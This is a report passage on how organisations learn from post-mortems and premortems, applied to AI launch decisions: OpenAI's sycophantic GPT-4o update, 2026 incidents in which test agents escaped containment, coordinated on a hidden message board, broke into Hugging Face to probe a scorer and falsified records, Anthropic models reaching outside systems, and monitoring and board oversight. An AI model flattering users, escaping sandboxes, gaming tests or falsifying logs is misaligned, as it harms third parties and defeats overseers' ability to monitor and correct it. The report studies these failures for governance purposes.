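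A later meta-analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2020) covered 61 studies and found a larger average effect of 0.79, according to Muñoz (2022). Australian Catholic University rates the meta-analysis as fairly low quality, because it did not analyse how much the findings varied between studies and its checks for publication bias gave mixed results. Many of the same experiments probably appear in both meta-analyses, so the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

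The two analyses also disagree about what makes a debrief work. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found an effect of 0.75 with an impartial facilitator and 0.25 without one, though only two samples lacked a facilitator. QIC-WD's *After-Action Reviews* reports that in Keiser and Arthur's data, teams did better when they led their own reviews. Keiser and Arthur also found that reviews worked better with an objective record of the event, such as a video or documents, whereas video and similar aids made almost no difference in Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's earlier analysis.

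Forty of the 46 samples in the 2013 analysis came from simulations, and the average debrief lasted 18 minutes. The other six samples came from real work and showed a similar effect (0.56). Few researchers have tested whether the gains last. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance*, an experiment with 84 people on a firefighting simulator, describes earlier research on this as "meager".

### Rockets and surgeons

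Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied whether organisations that launch rockets into orbit learn from their successes and failures. Their data covered more than 4,600 launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while successes brought no similar gain. Madsen and Desai estimated that organisations retained 89% of what they learned from a failure after a year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

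They also found that organisations learned little from near-misses, such as the foam strikes on NASA's shuttles before it lost Columbia. They suggested that assigning accountability helped organisations retain the lessons of a failure, but that looking for scapegoats could hinder this.

Individuals may learn differently. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts over ten years as they took up a new kind of bypass operation in which the heart keeps beating. The study covered 6,516 operations and counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital. It adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, and for lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

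Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19% higher odds that the next patient would die, and each earlier success with about 0.7% lower odds. A death under another surgeon at the same hospital was associated with about 3.5% lower odds, though this last result was statistically weak (p < 0.10). KC and colleagues suggest this is because surgeons blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, but see another surgeon's failure as a mistake they can avoid.

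If that is right, people from other teams should attend a post-mortem, because they may learn more than the team that failed. But the study can't rule out other explanations. For example, a surgeon who starts accepting patients who are sicker in ways the records don't capture would also have a series of deaths followed by more deaths.

Francesca Gino, the study's third author, later faced accusations of fraud over other research. Seadle's *The Many Co-Authors Project* describes how one of her co-authors began to re-check the data in their joint papers. The surgeon study is a different paper, and its data came from patient records.

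### How random failures can look like learning

Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a statistical problem that may affect the rocket study and similar studies. These studies typically predict each result from the number of earlier successes and the number of earlier failures.

Even if failures are completely random, a regression on past successes and failures will appear to show learning from failure. For example, the attempts that come after exactly two failures form a series of successes that ends with the third failure, because the next attempt comes after three failures and belongs to another group. The only failure in the group therefore comes when the total of past successes is at its highest for that group. The same is true of every group except possibly the last, so the regression will estimate that past successes make failure more likely.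 Since the overall failure rate is not rising, this has to be balanced by an estimate that past failures make failure less likely.

Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random data, and the standard method found statistically significant effects in most of them. They then tried a simpler test on more than 111,000 liver transplants in the United States. Just over 1% of patients died within a day. After such a death, the next patient's risk was about 0.7 percentage points higher, whereas quick learning by the hospital should have lowered it. Deaths two to ten transplants earlier made no clear difference.

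This test would miss slow improvement over several years, and Bennett and Snyder say that their results do not necessarily refute the earlier studies, which used various adjustments. But the problem would bias results in the same direction as Madsen and Desai's main finding, so that finding is weaker evidence than one might expect from 4,600 launches. The problem is less likely to explain what KC and colleagues found about surgeons' own records, because that pattern was in the opposite direction.

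### How far this is from a launch decision

All this evidence comes from work that people repeat. In most of the debriefing studies, participants tried a similar task soon afterwards. The surgeons each performed an average of about 90 of the recorded operations and usually knew within days or weeks whether the patient had survived. Even the rocket organisations knew within hours or days whether a satellite had reached orbit.

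An AI company makes a few major launch decisions a year, each about a different model. Harm may appear months later, and it may be unclear whether the model caused it. These conditions may make it hard to learn from post-mortems. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus accept that organisations learn from failure where causes are fairly clear and failures are uncommon. They consider it an open question whether organisations learn from failed innovative experiments, where causes are obscure and failures frequent.

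The rocket and surgery studies also measured the effect of experience, not of reviews. Neither compared failures followed by a careful post-mortem with failures followed by a poor one. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that reviews help teams carry out familiar tasks, which at an AI company might include running safety tests or responding to incidents. Whether reviews improve decisions about whether to launch is largely untested.

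### Hindsight

Post-mortem reviewers know how the decision turned out, so they are prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the bias in 1975 with short descriptions of historical, political and clinical cases. People who knew how a case had ended judged that ending more probable than people who did not know. Vohs (2012) reports in *Hindsight Bias* that more than 800 papers have since dealt with the subject, and describes the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that people felt before the event.

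Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated outcome bias in 1988. In one of their cases, a doctor decides to perform a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. Participants rated the decision more favorably if the patient lived, even though they were told the same odds in both versions. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, 2016) describes outcome bias as related to hindsight bias, because in both cases people struggle to ignore what they now know.

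In the example of the model that fails in Welsh, on 2 June the contractor's report may have been one of forty that month, most of them false alarms, although it looks decisive to anyone who reads it in July. The reviewers should therefore read the other 39 before concluding that the team ignored an obvious warning. If several of those looked just as serious but turned out to be false alarms, the company needs a better way to sort its reports, because telling people to take warnings more seriously would not help them choose between forty of them.

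A more reliable remedy is to write a decision record before the outcome is known. For a launch, it could contain the evidence, the main reasons for and against, any objections, and each person's estimate of the chance of a specific event, such as a serious incident within 90 days. The event needs a definition strict enough that nobody can later dispute whether it happened. People should write down their estimates before discussing them, so that nobody copies the chief executive's.

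### How to score past forecasts

Suppose a company has such records for ten launches. Its launch team put the chance of a serious incident at 5% before six of them and at 20% before the other four.

| Forecast | Launches | Incidents expected | Incidents that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.8 | 2 |
| All | 10 | 1.1 | 3 |

The team expected about one incident and had three. If its forecasts had been right and the launches independent, the chance of three or more incidents would have been about 8%. This is good reason to suspect that the team was too optimistic, but it doesn't prove it.

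The Brier score measures the accuracy of the whole record. It is the average of (f − o)² across launches, where f is the forecast probability of an incident and o is 1 if there was an incident and 0 if there was not. Lower is better. A forecast of 5% adds 0.0025 to the sum if nothing happens and 0.9025 if there is an incident, so a confident forecast that turns out wrong raises the score much more than one that turns out right. This team scores 0.23 over the ten launches.

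A forecast of 30% for every launch would have scored 0.21, slightly better than the team's forecasts, although the team could only have known in hindsight that 30% was the right average. If the team had doubled each of its forecasts, to 10% and 40%, it would have scored 0.19. This suggests that the team can tell riskier launches from safer ones but underestimates the risk of both. Ten launches are too few to be sure, but it would be sensible to treat the team's next 5% forecast as closer to 10%.

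This calculation must include the seven launches that went well. If the company reviewed only the three incidents, it would find forecasts of 5%, 20% and 20%, which would look far too low. But if those three incidents had occurred across thirty launches with the same mix of forecasts, the total would have been close to the expected 3.3.

The method has two important gaps. A cancelled launch has no result, so nobody can score the forecasts that led to the cancellation. And a disaster with a chance of 1% or less will almost certainly never appear in a record of this length. Companies can partly make up for this by also forecasting things they will soon find out, such as whether outside testers will get past the model's safeguards within a month. Skill at those forecasts is some evidence of skill at forecasting rarer events, though it may not carry over completely.

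### Premortems

A team can also get some of the benefit of hindsight before it decides by holding a premortem. The members imagine that the project has failed, spend a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, read them out in turn, and use the list to strengthen the plan.

In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) supported the method with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins, in *The premortem*, quotes him as saying that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Writers on management often repeat the number, but it probably means only that people listed more reasons. Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, some of which they were to treat as certain and others only as possible. Such an experiment can count people's reasons but can't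 show that they are correct, because an imagined event has no true cause to compare them with. The 30% also doesn't measure how many projects a premortem would save.

Beth Veinott and colleagues tested the premortem in 2010. They asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an outbreak of H1N1 flu, using one of several methods. Students who did a premortem, in which they imagined that the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

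Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and nobody carried out the plan to see whether it worked. The students' confidence may have recovered because they fixed real weaknesses, or simply because having an answer to each one reassured them. Such reassurance would be dangerous at a launch meeting.

Some studies have measured results as well as confidence. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) had 52 army cadets work in teams on six timed field exercises, three with a premortem and three with a standard military method. *Premortem light* describes a similar comparison using a shortened premortem, and reports that teams using it made better plans and fewer errors and took no longer overall. The tasks were again short, with quick results.

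Evidence from larger projects is less rigorous. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run sites for the US Department of Energy, reviewed 39 premortems over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site and strongly favoured the technique. But the reviewers were practitioners who already thought highly of it.

Keeping premortems confidential can also conflict with keeping decision records. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who used premortems in government, warn that the results may leak and reduce support for a plan, and that some participants may use the exercise to weaken the plan itself. They held theirs quietly, in a trusted group, and wrote nothing down. An AI company has similar reasons for caution, since a list of ways its model could hurt people would interest journalists and opposing lawyers. But without a record, nobody can later check which of the team's fears came true, or whether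 anyone acted on them before the launch.

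## Post-mortems at AI companies: the GPT-4o update and the agent incidents of 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. A week after the launch, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes what the company knew beforehand in enough detail for readers to judge the decision to launch separately from its outcome.

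### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI checked updates to GPT-4o in four ways before releasing them:

| Check | What it involved | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Sets of test questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Experienced staff used the model and judged how it behaved | Some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
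| Safety evaluations | Mostly tests for direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| A/B tests | A small group of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared ratings and usage | Users seemed to like it |

The fault came from reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

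The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because some testers had a bad feeling about it. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well.

The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collected some of the responses users had reported by then. One user had told ChatGPT about stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

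### Why the ratings won

The A/B test was a poor check for this fault because the model's training and the test both relied partly on users' ratings. A model that has learned to please people too much should do well on such a test.

A good A/B result can't be reassuring about flattery if flattery makes a good result more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one update in ten makes the model seriously over-agreeable, and that such an update has a 95% chance of a good A/B result, against 70% for a sound one. A good result then raises the chance of a problem slightly, from 10% to 13%. If testers also feel that something is off with 60% of the bad updates and 20% of the sound ones, their unease raises the chance further, to 31%.

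The offline evaluations were no more informative about sycophancy because none of them tested for it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

The testers also had no formal way to delay the launch over their concerns. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, while OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress. Like Boisjoly with his worry about the O-rings, the testers could not quantify their doubts, while everyone else had data. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's, thought the biggest mistake was putting the automated evaluations and A/B tests ahead of the experts' judgment.

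OpenAI has a partial defence, because its testers may also have felt that something was slightly off about earlier updates that turned out fine. If they complained about every update, ignoring them once more was a reasonable mistake. The company's account doesn't include that history, and GPT-4o had received only five major updates in about a year, too few to establish how reliable the testers' instincts were.

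But OpenAI could have delayed the update without cancelling it, taken a few days to ask the testers what felt wrong, and then looked for the problem in longer conversations. The company thought the update too subtle to announce in advance, so a short delay would probably have done very little harm.

### Would a reviewer or a recusal have helped?

An independent reviewer who only read the same scores would probably have approved the update too. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. A reviewer who asked to see the test for each rule in that document would have found none for sycophancy, and might have caught the problem. The reviewer would also have needed the power to delay the launch, because OpenAI went ahead despite a warning from its own testers.

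The effect of recusal is harder to assess because OpenAI did not disclose who made the decision or what they stood to gain. Georgetown Law was still asking in July 2025 who had authorised the release. Someone with no stake in ChatGPT's success would have seen the same misleading numbers, so recusal alone might have changed nothing. But it might have helped a little, since someone who gains nothing from a model's popularity may be quicker to ask whether the model is good.

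OpenAI's account follows the blameless style of engineering post-mortems. It explains the missing test well, but it doesn't examine whether anyone's incentives affected how they read the evidence.

### Following the promises

OpenAI's most important promise was to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

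These promises address the failure directly, but none had a named owner or a deadline, so outsiders could not tell when one was overdue. According to Georgetown Law, by the end of July 2025 OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a behaviour problem has since blocked a release. A company doesn't have to announce a model it decides not to launch, and a delay may look like an ordinary change of schedule. In August 2026 OpenAI paused training, rather than a release, because of how its models behaved, but only after its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

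### Who investigated the agent incidents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing and running code. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability, agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own models were responsible and announced this the next day.

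OpenAI soon came under pressure to publish more. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged questions at a press event on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Hugging Face's chief executive asked OpenAI to release details of the hack for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

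According to OpenAI (2026), its own staff investigated the incidents under the oversight of its Safety and Security Committee, and the security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. Hugging Face prepared its own post-mortem, with contributions from OpenAI. OpenAI also invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate. OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs the same day.

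On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had accessed the systems of three other organisations during tests, starting in April. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic had told its model Claude that it had no internet access, but the configuration of the test environment allowed it. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything, and might never have found out if Anthropic had not investigated and told them.

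Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, opened a separate inquiry. Both companies had an interest in where the blame for the configuration fell, so an outside view was especially useful. Anthropic agreed to work with METR on an audit of its test environments, and said it would isolate them better and monitor more of the records of what its models do (InfoQ, 2026).

### OpenAI's investigation of itself

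OpenAI's own investigators could examine training, infrastructure and the conduct of colleagues. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), a summary of its full technical report, includes findings that embarrass the company. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board and did not understand what communication between the agents meant.

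That incident began when the agents' activity caused an outage on an internal server. The security team removed exposed passwords and other credentials, rebuilt the server and let the tests resume. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board, and within days they had gained access to Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had treated the outage as a server problem, much as NASA treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem. What the team saw in May did not reach the people who later needed the warning, and a Boeing reviewer's concerns about MCAS similarly failed to reach the people who needed them.

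OpenAI also concluded that better monitoring would have given it time to act. It already had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes as it works, but had not used them on these tests. The company estimates that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

This estimate may be too favourable. During the investigation, OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. If the August system included those improvements, it was tested on behaviour it had already been improved to recognise. A different incident would be a fairer test. In October, a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*.

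### Six days at OpenAI

The outside inquiry was much narrower. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six concerned which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, and the investigators found that it had. An estimated 30% to 40% of the target programs were impossible to exploit in the intended way, which drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. The question was sensible, though its answer also shifts some attention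 from the model to the test.

OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and provided about 285 records of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A company that chooses the sample can unintentionally mislead an investigator. OpenAI invited the three back twice to deal with gaps in the data, and they eventually reviewed about 1,300 records, including the agents' unedited reasoning, along with 1.2 million entries from the message board.

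To check for missing records, they then picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their sample accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. As with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, they could check this without relying on the company's account.

The investigators could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from testing whether the model would behave the same way again.

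Three people could not read all the material, so they used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. Wijk and colleagues found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. A model reviewing agents with the same training may well have the same blind spots. But the investigators wrote that a similar inquiry would have been impossible in the time they had without AI help.

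OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside evaluators' report, except a general description of the scope and terms. The evaluators marked the cuts, one of which covered how the main model was trained and used, and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and they changed some of its emphasis and tone. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They will need OpenAI's consent for access to the next incident, much as an auditor on a fixed fee depends on the client for next year's contract.

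The inquiry still added a lot. In July OpenAI had said the models broke into Hugging Face to get solutions to the test, but the outside investigators concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They also found that about 7% of the records they examined contained falsified entries. Those they noticed were small experiments by the agents, but any future inquiry will rely on the same kind of record.

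### What METR had asked for

On 28 July, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. It is more ambitious than what followed:

| | METR's proposal | The inquiry at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
| Records | Complete records, or the test environments | About 1,300 records, most with small gaps |
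| Staff | Interviews | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Origin of the behaviour | Trace it to particular training runs | Out of scope |
| Planned fixes | Judge whether they would deal with the causes | Out of scope |
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR had accepted that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts sooner, as The Decoder noted in its summary of the proposal. By that standard, the six days were a good start. But METR's list of publications up to 5 November contains no fuller report on the OpenAI incident and no separate report on Anthropic's.

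The division of work left OpenAI to judge the questions where it had the most at stake. The outsiders established what the agents did over about a week. OpenAI alone examined how training had encouraged the behaviour, why its staff missed the warnings and whether its fixes were good enough. It was candid about the warnings, but admitting past mistakes is easier than judging impartially whether expensive training can safely resume.

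The outside inquiry also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked for a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment. Blumenthal (2026) cited a Time magazine report that quoted an OpenAI employee as saying "related incidents have been happening for a while". He also asked whether the company had restricted the information available to METR and Redwood.

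### The Senate hearing and the lawsuit

METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee hearing on the incidents on 30 September that policymakers needed "reliable, factual information" about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR's findings on the attack came from data that OpenAI had agreed to share. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation to appear (quoted in Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

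In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, published the day before the hearing, Toh (2026) argued that the government should examine systemic failures with a view to regulation. Unlike METR, Congress can compel people to testify and hand over documents, so its inquiry would not depend on invitations. But it would need technical help to understand the evidence, and its members have political interests of their own.

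Hawley wants AI developers to face product-liability standards (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). That would give companies more to lose from a bad launch, but it would do less to correct a sincere underestimate of the risk. The OpenAI managers who let the tests resume in July seem to have misunderstood the danger, and they probably would not have learned about the message board even if they had faced a larger fine.

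On 29 September the group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI called the lawsuit "completely without merit", Liu reported. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence, OpenAI may have to produce documents that METR and Redwood never saw.

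### OpenAI's pauses and staged reviews

In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security and safety work. When it published its report on 26 August, it was still holding back its largest planned training run until smaller tests gave more evidence that the models behaved as intended. OpenAI acknowledged significant costs and delays to its research.

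The company also began to write clearer rules about when staff must report a concern, who must respond, and who can stop or restart a run. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. When the monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

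The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue. In May, an early sign of trouble did not stop anything because nobody had shown how serious it was. The new rule will work only if false alarms are rare enough for staff to keep following it, and if managers don't punish people who pause an expensive run because of a false alarm.

A second pause followed within a month. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes this pause and the changes since. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, the company's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

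The September pause probably shows both that the August fixes were inadequate, since a model again reached the internet, and that the response had improved, since OpenAI stopped its most important work over limited access instead of waiting for a break-in. Better containment should make such escapes rarer, but better detection will make the company notice more of them, so the number of reported incidents will be a poor measure of progress.

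OpenAI now also reviews a model before its staff start using it for work, and again before public release. Each review is a chance to stop a model with a known behaviour problem before more people depend on it. A review before release could have stopped the GPT-4o update if it had included a test for sycophancy and the reviewers had been willing to act on the testers' unease.

The staged reviews would probably not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI was still testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators who test only the finished model could not have caught the incident either, and that they need the same access as employees during development. Apollo was preparing to offer this kind of evaluation, so it stood to benefit from the conclusion.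 But the facts support it, because the first unauthorised messages appeared during training in May, two months before the attack, and the model was never meant for public release.

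## Who decides on a launch at OpenAI and Anthropic

An evaluator with full access can find a fault in a model, but the company's leaders still decide whether to launch it. OpenAI and Anthropic reach that decision in similar steps:

| Step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the risk assessment | Safety staff | Safety staff |
| Review | Safety Advisory Group, an internal body | Colleagues, and in some cases outside reviewers |
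| Approval | The company's leadership | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Power to overrule | Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI | The board of directors, and in special cases the Long-Term Benefit Trust |

Employees do most of the work in the first two steps. They answer to the chief executive, and almost all of them own part of the company.

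### OpenAI's internal reviewers

OpenAI's safety staff write one report on what a model can do and another on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group studies both and recommends what to do next. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and gives this group a high mark. The paper also notes that OpenAI's leaders can accept the remaining risk themselves and can decide without the group.

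Before a release, OpenAI records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. It has sometimes treated a model as having reached a dangerous level without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. This rightly puts the burden of proof on showing that the model is safe, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the Challenger launch was unsafe.

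The reviewers' position is less secure. Saunders pointed out that, under the exit agreements OpenAI used when he left, the company could have fired a group member who dissented and then pressed them to give up in writing the right to discuss the dispute, even with the government. Regardless of those agreements, the members work for the people they advise.

Leaders can also reorganise the teams that write the assessments. According to Lopatto and Field (2026), about 200 people worked on safety at OpenAI in May 2026, including a preparedness team responsible for the Preparedness Framework. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded this team in July. OpenAI maintains that the team still exists (Constantin, 2026).

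### Launches that bypassed review

OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest commercial partner, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review risky releases of OpenAI's models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. When The New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft first denied it and then confirmed it.

Microsoft went ahead without asking the board, so better judgement on the board would not have prevented this. A review body needs a way to find out about launches that nobody has brought to it. Preferably, it should also have technical control over the release, so that staff cannot switch a model on until the reviewers have signed.

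A similar allegation came up at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer claimed that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Piedmont Exedra reported that an expert witness on nonprofit governance said a board would find such conduct unacceptable, but he was assuming the lawyer's account was true. The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal. The lawsuit was mainly about whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict does not settle what happened with GPT-4 Turbo.

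### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee, which checks launch decisions, in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He withdrew that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist on OpenAI's board, became the committee's chair. Altman's withdrawal was a limited form of recusal, because he still runs the company whose leaders approve launches.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept some control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to object in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by critics of the restructuring, explains the concessions in detail in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*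 (2025). The critics called the final version a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal.

Under the agreement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Its chair cannot sit on the company's board. This arrangement is closer to a real veto than what NASA's technical authorities had in 2006, when Griffin overruled them.

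Kolter testified at the trial that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" twice, and that its requests for more information had held up other launches. He said nobody had resisted. But he didn't give enough detail, such as why the committee intervened, for the public to judge the decisions. The two delays show that the committee is not purely ceremonial, but there is no public example of it refusing a launch outright, and we can't tell from the delays whether it catches most of the launches it should.

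Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's progress on the agreement in September:

| Condition | Position in September 2026, in the campaign's view |
|---|---|
| The committee can halt releases | Met |
| The committee's chair sits only on the nonprofit's board | Presumably met |
| Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions | In the company's charter, but possibly not followed |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Doubtful, because many have business ties to OpenAI or the sector |
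| The company gives the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs | Doubtful, with no sign of dedicated oversight staff |
| The company has a conflict-of-interest policy | Uncertain, because OpenAI has not disclosed the details |
| A second director sits only on the nonprofit's board by late October 2026 | Not yet met |

The campaign is not neutral, since three of the five people who signed the review work for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which sued OpenAI the same month over the Hugging Face attack. However, most of the facts behind these ratings are easy to check, and several of the ratings favour OpenAI.

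The most serious weakness is that the boards of the nonprofit and the company overlap. In September every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the company, so every other member of the committee had duties to both. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, each run a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. The company's board decides which of its own directors count as independent.

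Shareholders can also remove directors, which could discourage a director from delaying a profitable launch, but this threat looks weak for now. Removal takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The nonprofit received 26% of the shares in the restructuring. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director without the nonprofit's support. They would need 78% if new share issues cut the nonprofit's holding to 15%.

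Lack of information may limit the committee more than lack of power. Its members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees. On 27 June 2026, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the company's tests of hacking ability but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about this or the earlier warnings. If it didn't know, it could not have used its veto in response, just as the NASA officials who never heard about the O-rings could not use theirs.

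Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, which the nonprofit has no duty to carry out. Still, the description is odd, because a committee of the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

### Writing the rules while a model waits

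OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous abilities into levels, the highest of which is Critical. Saunders recalls that the first draft left open whether the company would release a model it knew was Critical. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether the company might sometimes want to. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release models rated High or Critical unless OpenAI could first reduce the risk, and the company agreed. Many or all of the people who spoke up have since left.

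In 2026 OpenAI had to decide how to handle an actual Critical model. It announced in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that its then-unreleased model Astra might have reached that level for cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

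The existing version of OpenAI's framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain complains that the company was therefore improvising its safeguards. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework and had slowed its training in the meantime. It has since released Astra.

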